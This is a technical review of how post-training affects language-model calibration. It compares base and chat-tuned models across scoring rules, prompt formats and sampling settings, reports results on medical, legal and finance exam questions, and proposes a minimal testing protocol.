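A second version of BaseCal tests more directly whether tuning destroyed the information. A linear map converts the chat-tuned model's final internal state into an estimate of the base model's, and the base model's output layer turns that estimate into probabilities. Tan and colleagues trained the map on up to 10,000 questions per dataset, without the correct answers. This version's average ECE over all models and datasets was 0.186, compared with 0.164 when the base model read every answer itself.

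The map also worked about as well on datasets it had not been trained on. It is a fixed table with no information about the answers to new questions, so the chat-tuned model must still contain the information that separates safe answers from doubtful ones. Tuning changed how that information affects the output probabilities but did not remove all of it.

The base model is an imperfect reference. On two harder question sets, Natural Questions and SQuAD, the ECE was still between 0.21 and 0.32 when the base model supplied the confidence. If those errors are overconfidence, some of it was there before post-training. But the errors may also come from the confidence measure, which averages token probabilities. If a model gives the first token of a drug's name 30% and the next two tokens 95% each, because the first makes them easy to guess, the average is 73%, while the model's confidence in the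 whole name is only about 27%.

The corrections that Tan and colleagues tested also show that sharpening is not the full explanation. For Llama 3.1 8B, a temperature fitted on one dataset and applied to another gave an ECE about 9 points higher, on average, than a temperature fitted on the dataset it was applied to. If tuning had multiplied every logit by the same number, and the base model had been calibrated on every dataset, one temperature would have worked for all of them, so at least one of those conditions must be false.

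A higher temperature also does not make the wording more cautious. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports that models used more boosters than hedges even at the maximum temperature.

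## Ruling out differences that come from the test and not the training

A gap in measured confidence between a base model and its chat-tuned version may not come from their training, because the two can respond differently to the same test. Most of the choices a tester makes, from writing the prompt to calculating the expected calibration error (ECE), change the size of the gap, and at least one, the rule for scoring answers longer than one token, can reverse it.

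### Solved examples and stray spaces

A prompt can include a few solved examples before the question (few-shot) or none (zero-shot). *Investigating Uncertainty Calibration of Aligned Language Models under the Multiple-Choice Setting* (He, Cui and colleagues, 2023) tested Llama base models and their chat-tuned versions both ways. Without examples, the base models looked underconfident because they often assigned a low probability to starting a reply with an answer letter. The chat-tuned models were overconfident with or without examples.

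He and colleagues explain the difference by splitting the probability of a letter in two:

$$p(\text{B})=p(\text{reply starts with a letter})\times p(\text{B}\mid\text{reply starts with a letter})$$

Suppose a base model answering a multiple-choice question gives a 40% probability to starting with a letter and, if it does, a 60% probability to B. The raw probability of B is then 24%. If such answers are right 60% of the time, the model looks 36 points underconfident, but only because the prompt didn't indicate the answer format. A tester who compared signed gaps (confidence minus accuracy) before and after post-training would then overestimate how much it had raised confidence.

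A low total probability for the four answer letters is the warning sign. Dividing each letter's probability by that total largely solves the problem. *Mind the Gap* (2025) did this, and its Llama 3.1 8B base model had an ECE on MMLU of 0.005 without examples and 0.004 with five.

Examples in the prompt can also push a model towards a particular letter. In *My Answer is C*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) gave Llama 2 70B Chat a sample question that ended "Answer: C" before asking it survey questions. C was then its most probable first letter about 85% of the time, compared with 32% when the prompt only told it to start with a letter. A tester should therefore spread the correct letters evenly across the examples and give both versions of the model the same examples.

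Even the space after "Answer:" matters. It can be the last token of the prompt, or it can form one token with the letter that follows. *Mind the Gap* measured ECE on MMLU both ways, and its 15 models include four base and chat-tuned pairs:

| Model | Base, separate space | Chat-tuned, separate space | Base, joined space | Chat-tuned, joined space |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.026 | 0.042 | 0.005 | 0.038 |
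| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.015 | 0.039 | 0.012 | 0.049 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.074 | 0.203 | 0.017 | 0.204 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 0.014 | 0.128 | 0.005 | 0.120 |

The chat-tuned version is worse in every pair under both conventions, but for Llama 3.1 8B, joining the space to the letter roughly doubles the apparent harm from post-training, from 0.016 to 0.033. Joining them is the better default because it gave higher accuracy for all 15 models.

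### Replies that start with "Sure"

Taking the most probable first letter as a model's answer makes sense only if the model would have started its reply with a letter. Many chat-tuned models start with "Sure" or a refusal. Wang and colleagues had six of them write out answers to MMLU questions, used a classifier to identify the option chosen in each reply, and compared that option with the most probable first letter. The two differed on 51.4% of questions for Llama 2 7B Chat, 13.2% for the 70B version and 9.0% for Mixtral 8x7B.

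If a model assigns 98% probability to "Sure" and 2% to the four answer letters combined, scaling that 2% up to 100% produces a confidence for an answer the model may never have written. The first-letter method also lowers measured accuracy. Llama 2 7B Chat scored 34.9% by first letter and 41.0% by written answer, and *Look at the Text* (2024) reports 30.2% and 50.8% for the chat-tuned Gemma 7B. If Gemma's confidence were the same under both methods, the first-letter method would add about 20 points to its apparent overconfidence.

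Stricter instructions helped most of the models but did not remove the mismatch. Placing "Answer:" at the start of the assistant's turn, as Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues did, is a better control because it makes "Sure" an unlikely next token. The tester should still have the model write out a few hundred answers and report how often they match the letters. Wang and colleagues tested models from 2023, and the larger Llama models' answers matched more often, so the problem may be smaller in current models.

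### Scoring the letter or the full answer

A tester can avoid using answer letters by scoring the full text of each option, but then different wordings of the same answer compete for probability, as *Surface Form Competition* (2021) describes. An option can also be improbable for reasons unrelated to the question, such as containing a rare drug name.

*Choices Speak Louder than Questions* (Cho, So and Lee, 2025) measured how much the answer options alone influence a model's choice by deleting the question and checking how much of the model's preference between its top two options remained. The options influenced the choice more than the question did in roughly 50–60% of cases when the prompt did not list the options and the model scored the full text of each one, compared with 20–40% when the prompt listed them. Chat-tuned models were less affected than their base versions in all but one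 case, so scoring full text could distort a base model's results more than those of its chat-tuned version.

Listing the options and scoring letters is therefore the safer choice for a large model, though a small one may not be able to match answers to letters. *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* (Qian, Samuel and colleagues, 2026) found that full-text scoring tracked the progress of 2-billion-parameter models better than letter scoring did, and that letter scoring became more competitive as models grew. Letter scoring can also fail completely if a model chooses the same letter every time. A tester can detect this by shuffling the options and counting how often the model chooses each letter.

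### Summed or averaged scores

A tester can score a full-text answer of several tokens by adding up the tokens' log-probabilities or by averaging them. Averaging offsets the penalty that adding puts on longer answers.

Rasmussen and Qin (2026), in *When Calibration Depends on the Scoring Rule*, show how much this choice can matter. They gave three 7-billion-parameter models 2,000 sentences from medical abstracts to label as BACKGROUND, OBJECTIVE, METHODS, RESULTS or CONCLUSIONS. The models were the base version of Mistral v0.3, its chat-tuned version Mistral-Instruct, and BioMistral, a model with further training on medical papers. Rasmussen and Qin used two prompts, each with five solved examples, and converted the five label scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The models' results at full precision were:

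| Model and prompt | Accuracy, summed | Accuracy, averaged | ECE, summed | ECE, averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Instruct, prompt with delimiters | 69.1% | 69.4% | 0.270 | 0.041 |
| Mistral-Instruct, bare prompt | 66.7% | 66.4% | 0.211 | 0.157 |
| BioMistral, prompt with delimiters | 63.2% | 63.5% | 0.117 | 0.259 |
| BioMistral, bare prompt | 69.5% | 69.7% | 0.104 | 0.296 |
| Mistral base, prompt with delimiters | 36.1% | 30.4% | 0.159 | 0.055 |
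| Mistral base, bare prompt | 53.2% | 48.7% | 0.063 | 0.183 |

Rasmussen and Qin repeated the test on two compressed versions of each model, for six conditions in all. Averaged over the six, Mistral-Instruct's ECE fell from 0.237 with summed scores to 0.096 with averaged ones, while BioMistral's rose from 0.097 to 0.290. Neither model's accuracy moved by more than 1.4 points in any condition. The Brier score showed the same reversal, so the way the researchers grouped answers into bins can't be what caused it.

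The comparison between the base model and Mistral-Instruct, which bears directly on the effect of post-training, also reverses. The base model had the lower ECE in all six conditions with summed scores, but the higher ECE in all six with averaged scores. A tester who used only averages would have concluded that post-training improved calibration.

Label length produces such effects in two ways. One is the penalty for length, since RESULTS has three tokens and CONCLUSIONS has five. Suppose a model gives RESULTS a summed score of −3 and CONCLUSIONS −5. Considering only these two labels, its confidence in RESULTS is

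$$\frac{e^{-3}}{e^{-3}+e^{-5}}\approx 88\%$$

Both averages are −1, so with averaged scores its confidence falls to 50%.

Averaging also flattens the probabilities when all labels have the same length, because dividing every score by four is the same as temperature scaling with a temperature of 4. Take two invented models that choose between two four-token labels and are each right 75% of the time:

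| Model | Difference between summed scores | Confidence, summed | Confidence, averaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp | 4.0 | 98% | 73% |
| Mild | 1.1 | 75% | 57% |

Summing makes the sharp model look 23 points overconfident and the mild one perfectly calibrated. Averaging makes the sharp model look almost calibrated and the mild one 18 points underconfident. Both methods give the higher score to the same label, so accuracy doesn't change.

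This probably explains much of what happened to Mistral-Instruct and BioMistral. When Rasmussen and Qin fitted temperatures to the summed scores, they got 2.2 to 4.6 for Mistral-Instruct, close to the length of the labels, and only 1.3 to 1.7 for BioMistral. Averaging would therefore roughly correct Mistral-Instruct and overcorrect BioMistral. They did not fit temperatures to the averaged scores, so they could not say whether the reversal would remain after that adjustment.

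Only summed scores give the model's actual probabilities for the five labels. *Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2025) found that averaging also favours phrases with predictable endings. Averaging can be a reasonable way to improve accuracy, but a study of calibration should report summed scores first and use averages as a check. Single-token letters avoid the issue because their sum and average are equal.

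The experiment has weaknesses. An automated search chose the two prompts by testing them on BioMistral with 100 sentences from the test data, which may have favoured that model. Mistral-Instruct ran without its chat template. Rasmussen and Qin also tried letters in place of the full labels, but BioMistral gave every sentence the same label in five of nine usable runs.

### Paraphrases and sampling temperature

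For open questions, researchers often sample several answers and treat disagreement among them as a sign of uncertainty. The result then depends on the wording of the question. Cox, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping from Meaning*, compared the base and chat versions of Llama 2 7B on 1,000 questions from each of two trivia sets. They sampled 12 answers per question, either all from one wording or divided among up to six paraphrases, and measured how widely the answers varied in meaning. AUROC shows how well that variation separated wrong answers from right ones:

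| Question set | Wordings | AUROC, base | AUROC, chat | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 1 | 87.5% | 79.2% | 8.3 |
| TriviaQA | 6 | 88.1% | 83.6% | 4.5 |
| Natural Questions | 1 | 77.8% | 68.1% | 9.7 |
| Natural Questions | 6 | 77.9% | 73.1% | 4.8 |

Using six wordings instead of one barely changed the base model's score but removed about half of the chat model's disadvantage. A test with one wording would therefore have made post-training look about twice as harmful by this measure.

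Cox and colleagues also calculated the share of variation that came from differences between wordings. With two wordings of each Natural Questions item, it was 25.5% for the base model and 32.1% for the chat model, where chance alone would give 16.7%. They conclude that the chat model is more sensitive to wording. But the share would also rise if post-training had only made answers to the same wording more alike, which is another form of sharpening. The study covers only one pair of small models from 2023, and the gap between them was smaller on TriviaQA, at 34.0% for the base model and 38.0% for the chat model.

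Requests for stated confidence have the same weakness. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) kept each answer fixed and asked DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 for their confidence using different but equivalent requests. The stated confidence moved by 4 to 8 points on average, and it crossed an 80% threshold for 4% to 9% of answers.

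A low sampling temperature can make a model look overconfident. If a model assigns three drugs probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, it will name the first about 73% of the time at temperature 0.6 and every time at temperature 0. Chatbot products may use settings that the tester can't see or change. To compare training stages, both versions should run at temperature 1 without discarding unlikely tokens. Cox and colleagues used a temperature of 0.6, but they used it for both Llama versions.

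### Reasoning before the answer

A chat-tuned model may reason at length before it answers, while the base model answers at once. The probability of the final letter then depends on that reasoning. If the reasoning ends "so the answer is B", the letter B will get a probability of nearly 100%, even if the steps were doubtful. Suppose 30 of 50 attempts end in B and 20 in C. Within each attempt, the chosen letter gets a probability of about 99%, but the model chooses B in only 60% of attempts.

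Reasoning before answering can raise a model's calibration error as much as post-training does. In *Mind the Gap*, the ECE of the Llama 3.1 8B base model rose from 0.005 to 0.038 when it reasoned first, which matches the ECE of its chat-tuned version answering directly. *Multiple Choice Questions* (2025) reports that reasoning made models more confident in both right and wrong answers, with a larger increase for wrong ones.

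The evidence on stated confidence is less consistent. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (2025) found better calibration in reasoning models, even where they were less accurate than other models. *Reasoning about Uncertainty* (2025) looked only at questions that models got wrong at every level of reasoning effort. Going from low to high effort raised the ECE by 7 points for o3-mini and 2 points for Claude. Whichever result is typical, a tester should turn reasoning on for both versions or off for both. If it is on, the tester should measure confidence by the spread of answers over repeated attempts.

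### Unequal accuracy, wrong answer keys and bins

Post-training usually changes accuracy as well as confidence, so a tester should report accuracy and the signed gap alongside the ECE. The tester can also compare the two versions only on questions where both choose the same option, as Luo and colleagues did when they fitted temperatures. Accuracy on those questions is identical, so any difference in the signed gap must come from confidence. These questions tend to be easier, so this comparison should only supplement the full results.

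Errors in the answer key also make a model look overconfident. Meyer and colleagues checked by hand every answer their program had marked wrong. The program had rejected "Dolenz, The Monkees", for example, because the key had the name in another form. After they corrected such cases and dropped one disputed question, DeepSeek's accuracy rose from 86% to 90.9%. Automatic matching could penalise chat-tuned models in particular if they write longer answers than base models.

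ECE is biased upward in small samples. In a bin of 30 answers with 70% confidence, chance alone moves the observed accuracy by about 7 points on average, and because ECE averages the absolute gaps, these errors don't cancel. With ten bins, a perfectly calibrated model would have a measured ECE of about 0.05 on 285 questions and 0.02 on 2,000.

This probably affects the six-pair comparison by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues. They do not state how many questions they used, but 15 of their 18 accuracy figures match a whole number of right answers out of 285, which would be five questions for each of MMLU's 57 subjects. If they used 285, chance could account for nearly all the error they measured in five of the six base models. Chance can't explain why the chat-tuned Gemma 3 4B has an ECE of 0.384 in their test and about 0.204 in *Mind the Gap*. A difference in the prompt or in how the researchers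 extracted the probabilities must have contributed.

### Models that are not a true pair

These controls cannot isolate the effect of post-training if the two models also differ in other ways. BioMistral was built by training Mistral-Instruct v0.1, which was already instruction-tuned, on medical text. Comparing it with Mistral-Instruct v0.3 mixes the effect of the medical text with that of a newer model version, so Rasmussen and Qin do not attribute the difference to either.

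A model called "base" may still have been trained on instruction data late in pretraining. A tester needs the developer's account of which model each version came from, and should record the exact checkpoint, since developers can replace files without changing the name.

### A minimum protocol and the results that survive it

A comparison meant to show the effect of post-training should do at least the following:

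1. Use a chat-tuned model that descends directly from the base model, according to its developer.
2. Give both versions the same 2,000 or more questions, in several wordings, with shuffled options, and both with and without solved examples.
3. Score letters at temperature 1, and report their total probability and how often they match the written answers.
4. For longer answers, report summed scores first and averaged scores as a check, each before and after temperature scaling.
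5. Keep reasoning on for both versions or off for both.
6. Report accuracy, the signed gap, ECE and the Brier score, with margins of error.

The direction of the main result, that chat-tuned models have worse-calibrated letter probabilities than their base versions, is well supported. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues gave both versions the same plain prompt and scored single letters, so neither label length nor sampling can explain the gap they found. The Brier score worsened in all six pairs although accuracy improved. *Mind the Gap* found the same direction in four pairs, three of which were also in that study, and He and colleagues found it in older Llama models with and without examples. The size of the effect remains unsettled. For Llama 3.1 8B, it is 0.016, 0.033 or 0.051 depending on the test.

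The extra harm from the chat template is less certain. It appeared in all six pairs but averaged only 2.7 points, and a sample of 285 questions is too small to estimate it reliably for any single model.

Stated confidence is even weaker evidence. Its ECE rose after post-training by more than the shifts Meyer and colleagues got from rewording, but the models were rating wrong options as well as right ones. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also adjusted each possible reply for how probable it was without the question, so the percentage they recorded may differ from the one a user would see.

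The results for written answers most need replication. In *BaseCal*, Tan and colleagues measured confidence as an average over tokens, and for Mistral that kind of scoring was enough to reverse the comparison between the base and chat-tuned models.

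## Running the comparison on medical, bar-exam and finance questions

Most of the comparisons above combined all the subjects in MMLU. On medical exam questions alone, base models also had much lower calibration errors than chat-tuned ones. But few of the medical results compare a base model with its own chat-tuned version, and the legal results come only from post-trained models.

### What exam questions can show about advice

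Exams suit this research because every question has an agreed answer, usually a single letter. The exams require different skills, even within medicine. Martinez (2026), in *Multi-Agent Reasoning with Consistency Verification Improves Uncertainty Calibration in Medical MCQA*, reports that MedQA's case descriptions average 109 words, while MedMCQA questions average about 13 tokens and depend mostly on recall. Legal sets draw on the US bar exam, and many finance sets imitate the CFA exams for investment analysts.

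| Question set | What it tests | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| MedQA (1,273 US test questions) | Reaching a diagnosis or next step from a written case | Asking the patient about missing symptoms |
| MedMCQA (4,183 validation questions) | Recalling medical facts | Applying a fact to a particular patient |
| MMLU professional medicine (272 questions) | Cases like those in MedQA | Asking the patient about missing symptoms |
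| MMLU professional law (1,534 questions) and other bar-exam sets | Applying general US rules to short invented disputes | Local law, disputed evidence and the cost of going to court |
| CFA-style sets | Investment analysis and professional ethics, often with three options | The client's debts, taxes and plans |
| Sets built on company reports | Finding and calculating figures | Whether an investment suits the client |

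Exam questions probably make models look better calibrated than they would be as advisers, because the exam writer has already picked out the relevant facts and listed the possible answers. When Nananukul and Kejriwal removed the options from medical questions, average accuracy fell by 31 points. A model that is calibrated on MedQA could therefore still be overconfident with a patient. This matters less when comparing a base model with its chat-tuned version, because both get the same simplified questions.

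### GPT-4 and its base version

Nori, King and colleagues (2023), in *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems*, made an early comparison of this kind. The researchers, from Microsoft and OpenAI, had access to GPT-4's base version and gave it the same exams as the released model. Besides public question sets, they bought official practice material for the US medical licensing exam. The table shows the percentage of right answers, without solved examples in the prompt and with five:

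| Questions | Base, no examples | Released, no examples | Base, five examples | Released, five examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official self-assessment, Step 1 | 85.38 | 83.46 | 86.72 | 85.21 |
| Official self-assessment, Step 2 | 90.62 | 84.75 | 91.50 | 89.50 |
| MedQA, US, four options | 84.45 | 78.87 | 86.10 | 81.38 |
| MedMCQA | 73.42 | 69.52 | 73.66 | 72.36 |
| MMLU professional medicine | 93.75 | 93.01 | 92.65 | 93.75 |

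The base model did better in every comparison but one, where the released model led by three questions out of 272. Including solved examples in the prompt narrowed the base model's lead on MedMCQA from 3.9 points to 1.3, so some of the gap probably came from how the released model handled the format rather than from lost medical knowledge. The prompts also differed slightly because the released model received them as a conversation.

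If GPT-4's probabilities had stayed the same, its 5.6-point loss of accuracy on MedQA without examples would have added 5.6 points to the signed gap between its confidence and accuracy. But lower accuracy can't be the usual cause of overconfidence in newer open models, because post-training raised accuracy in all six pairs that Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested.

Nori and colleagues measured calibration, but they compared the released GPT-4 with GPT-3.5 instead of with its own base version. On the official questions where GPT-4's probability averaged 96%, it was right 93% of the time. GPT-3.5 was right only 55% of the time at similar confidence. Both models had been post-trained, so post-training does not always leave a large gap between confidence and accuracy. The two models differ in size, data and tuning, and the result doesn't show which of these mattered.

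Some of the official questions also show how a model handles missing information, though they were not designed to. Of the 2,173 self-assessment questions, 314 refer to an image, such as a photograph or graph, that the text-only version of GPT-4 could not see. With five examples in its prompt, it answered 69.8% of these correctly, compared with 89.5% of the others. A calibrated model's average confidence would also be about 20 points lower on the questions with missing images. If a base model's confidence fell that far but its chat-tuned version's did not, post-training would be the likely reason that the chat-tuned model's confidence did not reflect the missing images.

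### Base and chat-tuned models on MedMCQA

Luo and colleagues measured both kinds of model on MedMCQA. They also applied their temperature matching, which uses a base model to correct a chat-tuned one. Most of the chat-tuned models were matched to their own base versions, but for GPT-4o the researchers used three small, unrelated base models:

| Model | ECE | ECE after matching |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B, base | 4.4% | – |
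| Qwen2.5 7B, base | 7.0% | – |
| Llama 3 8B, base | 9.5% | – |
| Llama 3 70B, chat-tuned | 19.8% | 3.5% |
| GPT-4o, chat-tuned | 21.2% | 7.0–8.0% |
| Qwen2.5 72B, chat-tuned | 21.8% | 3.9% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite, chat-tuned | 26.6% | 1.7% |

The chat-tuned Llama and Qwen models in this table are about nine to ten times the size of the base models from the same families. Luo and colleagues found that calibration error on MedMCQA fell as chat-tuned models got larger, so size alone should have given the chat-tuned models here lower errors than the base models. Instead, their errors were two to three times as large. The table doesn't give accuracies, so it can't show how much of each error is overconfidence.

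The matched results are stronger evidence because they use the base versions of the same models. Matching cut the error of Llama 3 70B's chat-tuned version on medical questions to 3.5%, about the same as the 3.6% that Luo and colleagues got by fitting a temperature to questions with known answers. If the base version had been very overconfident on them, matching would have passed that overconfidence on to the chat-tuned version. The base version's confidence must therefore have been a good guide to accuracy, at least on the questions where both versions chose the same option.

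*Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (Xiao, Hou and colleagues, 2025), whose question sets include MedMCQA, reports calibration errors of 14.2% to 20.1% for several models after preference fine-tuning. Luo and colleagues found similar errors for the larger chat-tuned models.

### A closer pair from two studies

*Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English* (Mariya, November 2026) tested a chat-tuned counterpart to one of those base models. It covered two chat models, Qwen2.5 7B and Jais-adapted 7B, the latter built on Llama 2 and extended for Arabic. The English questions were 2,816 items from MedMCQA, and the Arabic questions were 4,927 items from MedAraBench, a set of medical exam questions.

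| Model and questions | Accuracy | Average confidence | ECE | ECE after temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, English | 56.1% | 94.8% | 0.386 | 0.068 |
| Qwen, Arabic | 43.0% | 91.6% | 0.486 | 0.035 |
| Jais, English | 36.9% | 61.1% | 0.242 | 0.042 |
| Jais, Arabic | 30.8% | 61.8% | 0.309 | 0.042 |

In all four rows, average confidence minus accuracy almost equals the ECE, so nearly all of the calibration error is overconfidence. Qwen assigned more than 99% probability to its chosen option on 68.9% of the English questions, but only 65.6% of those answers were correct.

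The base version of Qwen2.5 7B had an ECE of 7.0% in Luo and colleagues' test, compared with 38.6% for the chat-tuned version here. An ECE can't be smaller than the gap between average confidence and accuracy. If the base version had matched the chat-tuned version's average confidence of 94.8%, it would have needed to get at least 87.8% of the questions right to have an ECE of 7.0%. This is very unlikely for a model whose chat-tuned version got 56.1% right, so the base version must have been much less confident.

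The size of the difference is less certain, because the studies used different prompts, selections of questions and numbers of bins. Mariya also ran compressed versions of the models, and compression can change a model's probabilities. Even so, a 32-point difference is much larger than one would expect from the bins alone.

Scaling with a single temperature removed 82% to 93% of the calibration error, but the scaled confidence was much more useful for Qwen than for Jais. After scaling, Jais's confidence on almost every Arabic question was around 27% or 33%, only slightly above chance. When Mariya kept only the 20% of English questions each model was most confident about, Qwen's error rate fell from 43.9% to 9.8%, but Jais's fell only from 63.1% to 44.8%.

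Jais also chose option C on 49% of the English questions, although C was right on only 22%. MedMCQA's answer key is uneven, so always answering A would score 33.7%, not far below Jais's 36.9%. These results show how overconfident the two models are on medical questions. Because Mariya tested no base versions, the results can't show whether Jais's preference for C, or its overconfidence, began before post-training.

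### Stated confidence barely changes with accuracy

Tests of stated confidence have mostly used commercial chat models. Qin, Liu and Nguyen (2024), in *Enhancing Healthcare LLM Trust with Atypical Presentations Recalibration*, asked four of them for an answer and a percentage. The last column adds accuracy and ECE, which gives the average stated confidence if all of the error is overconfidence:

| Model and questions | Accuracy | ECE | Accuracy plus ECE |
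|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.0 Pro, MedQA | 47.2% | 0.369 | 84.1% |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro, MedMCQA | 55.1% | 0.297 | 84.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, MedQA | 52.6% | 0.351 | 87.7% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, MedMCQA | 55.5% | 0.323 | 87.8% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet, MedQA | 54.1% | 0.331 | 87.2% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet, MedMCQA | 56.5% | 0.306 | 87.1% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, MedQA | 75.6% | 0.133 | 88.9% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, MedMCQA | 70.7% | 0.188 | 89.5% |

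Accuracy ranged from 47% to 76%, but implied confidence stayed between 84% and 90%. GPT-4 Turbo was less overconfident than GPT-3.5 Turbo almost entirely because it got more questions right.

Martinez recorded average confidence directly and found the same pattern in the chat-tuned Qwen2.5 7B. When prompted to act as a lung specialist, the model averaged 89.9% confidence on 250 MedQA questions and 89.7% on 250 MedMCQA questions. It answered 54.4% of the MedQA questions correctly and 42.8% of the MedMCQA questions. Martinez had selected hard questions, on which copies of the model prompted as different specialists disagreed, so the gaps between confidence and accuracy are larger than they would be on a full exam. That selection doesn't explain why confidence was almost the same on both sets when accuracy was 11.6 points lower on MedMCQA.

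Some of the published figures are too odd to use. Qin and colleagues report 12.8% accuracy for Claude 3 Sonnet on PubMedQA, well below the 33% expected from guessing among three options. They report 39.4% for GPT-4 Turbo, whereas Nori and colleagues got about 75% with the earlier GPT-4. A scoring or formatting problem seems a more likely cause than poor knowledge. Luo and colleagues report an ECE of 69% for the stated confidence of Qwen2.5 72B on MedMCQA, which could reflect overconfidence only if the model got fewer than a third of the questions right.

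*Fact or Guesswork?* (2025), which tested judgements about single medical facts, reports that several small general-purpose models were overconfident at some confidence levels and underconfident at others.

### Difficulty and the comparison between fields

If a model's confidence is nearly constant, its overconfidence will be larger in whichever field has the harder questions. Suppose a model states 90% confidence in every answer but answers only 80% of medical questions and 60% of legal questions correctly. It is overconfident by 10 points in medicine and 30 in law, even though neither legal text nor legal training made it more confident.

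Accuracy also limits how large the gap can be:

$$\text{confidence}-\text{accuracy}\leq 1-\text{accuracy}$$

GPT-6 Sol got 94.6% of the ordinary MetaMedQA questions right, so its average confidence could have exceeded its accuracy by at most 5.4 points. Older exams therefore leave little room to detect overconfidence in the newest models, and a small gap between confidence and accuracy on MedQA could simply mean that the questions are too easy for them.

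*Large Legal Fictions* (2024) reports that GPT-4, GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and Llama 2 were all overconfident on questions about US court cases, Llama 2 by far the most. Calibration was worse on complex tasks, such as judging whether two precedents agree, and on questions about lower courts. Lower-court cases probably appear less often in pretraining text, which could explain more errors but not necessarily more overconfidence. The study doesn't include results for the base versions of these models, so it can't separate the effects of task difficulty, pretraining text and post-training.

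In John and colleagues' test on Indian contract law, differences in accuracy again account for nearly all of the difference in overconfidence between ChatGPT and Meta AI. Meta AI's overconfidence was about 23 points, compared with 30 points or more on MedQA for three of the models in Qin and colleagues' test. The two tests used different models, prompts and questions, so this doesn't show that models are better calibrated in law than in medicine.

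The large MMLU comparisons don't settle the matter either, because their main results combine all 57 subjects. Luo and colleagues weight each subject equally, so professional law counts for less than 2% of their average, although it makes up about 11% of MMLU's test questions. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues' sample probably included only about five professional law questions.

None of these studies gives a separate calibration figure for a base model on bar-exam, CFA or other finance questions. The consumer tests of chatbots' money advice counted errors but did not measure confidence. It is therefore still unknown whether the gap is larger in law or finance than in medicine.

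The number of answer options affects the comparison. MedQA has a five-option version and a four-option version, which drops one wrong option from each question. Without solved examples, the released GPT-4 got 74.7% right with five options and 78.9% with four. Comparing three-option CFA questions with four-option legal ones would partly measure this effect.

### An experiment that could separate the fields

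A direct test would use the six pairs that Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested, plus Olmo 3 and its checkpoint from before late pretraining. For each field and model, researchers would calculate how much overconfidence post-training added:

$$\Delta_{\text{field}}=(\text{conf}-\text{acc})_{\text{chat-tuned}}-(\text{conf}-\text{acc})_{\text{base}}$$

Each field needs about 2,000 questions. At 60% accuracy, this gives a margin of error of about 2 points, compared with 6 points for the 272 questions in MMLU professional medicine. MedQA and MedMCQA can supply the medical questions. MMLU professional law is about 500 questions short and would need to be supplemented with bar-exam practice questions. The finance questions could come from CFA-style mock exams. In each field, several hundred questions should be newer than the models' training data, because a model can be both more accurate and more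 confident on questions it has memorised.

Researchers should randomly remove wrong options until every question has three options left, then shuffle those. They should also sort the questions by difficulty, measured by the share of models in a separate group that answer each one correctly, and compare medicine, law and finance only on questions of similar difficulty.

Researchers could reuse Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues' three conditions by testing both versions with a plain prompt and the chat-tuned version again with the chat template. They should run each condition with no solved examples and with five from the same field. They would record the letter probabilities, then ask each version for its confidence in only the answer it chose.

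If the base models were close to calibrated in all three fields, and post-training made them similarly overconfident on equally hard questions in each, the professions' source texts would be an unlikely cause of the overconfidence. If a base model were calibrated in medicine but overconfident on equally hard legal questions, that would suggest a cause in its legal training text. Testing the earlier Olmo checkpoint would then show whether the overconfidence was present before late pretraining.

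Researchers could also use the same data to fit a temperature to a chat-tuned model's medical answers and apply it to the model's legal and financial answers. If the calibration error stayed low, the same correction would work across the professions, leaving little error that differences between their pretraining texts could explain.

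## Finding which part of post-training raises confidence

The gap between base and chat-tuned models shows that post-training changes a model's confidence, but it doesn't show whether supervised fine-tuning, preference fine-tuning or reinforcement learning on checkable answers is responsible. To separate their effects, researchers must test a model after each stage or train copies of it in different ways. The studies that do this seem to contradict each other, mostly because they measure different kinds of confidence and start from different models.

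### Supervised fine-tuning on general instructions

In 2023, Zhu and colleagues ran an early stage-by-stage test on the base model LLaMA-7B. They fine-tuned it separately on two sets of requests and responses, cut to the same size. An OpenAI model generated Alpaca, and volunteers wrote OpenAssistant. The researchers then measured ECE on three tasks: predicting the next token of ordinary text, predicting the first token of a name in Wikipedia text, and answering MMLU questions.

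Supervised fine-tuning generally worsened calibration, and training on Alpaca worsened it more than training on OpenAssistant. In almost every run, calibration got worse with further passes through the data. On MMLU, the OpenAssistant model was better calibrated than LLaMA after one pass, perhaps because it had learned to follow instructions, but its calibration declined quickly after that.

One likely reason is that a model trained three times on a small set of examples can fit them much better than new text. Zhu and colleagues attribute the difference between the two sets to variety. Many of the 52,000 Alpaca examples are alike because the OpenAI model expanded them all from 175 handwritten tasks. The damage was also much smaller when the researchers used LoRA, which trains a small set of extra parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged.

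Adding RLHF to the Alpaca model did not raise ECE significantly further. But this was a mild test of preference fine-tuning, because the training used LoRA again, GPT-4 had ranked the answers instead of people, and the model was already badly calibrated when RLHF began. The study is therefore only weak evidence that preference fine-tuning is harmless, though it does provide good evidence that supervised fine-tuning can harm calibration by itself.

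### Imitating an expert who never has doubts

The essay *Instruction tuning and autoregressive distribution shift* suggests why imitation could make a model overconfident. Pretraining text comes from people who may know things the model doesn't. If a physics professor writes that a certain method is the state of the art, the rest of the document will probably treat that as true, so the model learns to build on such claims. When a chat-tuned model writes its own answer, it builds in the same way on claims it had no basis for. Fine-tuning adds to the problem by training the model to write like an ideal expert, who rarely stops halfway through an answer to admit a mistake.

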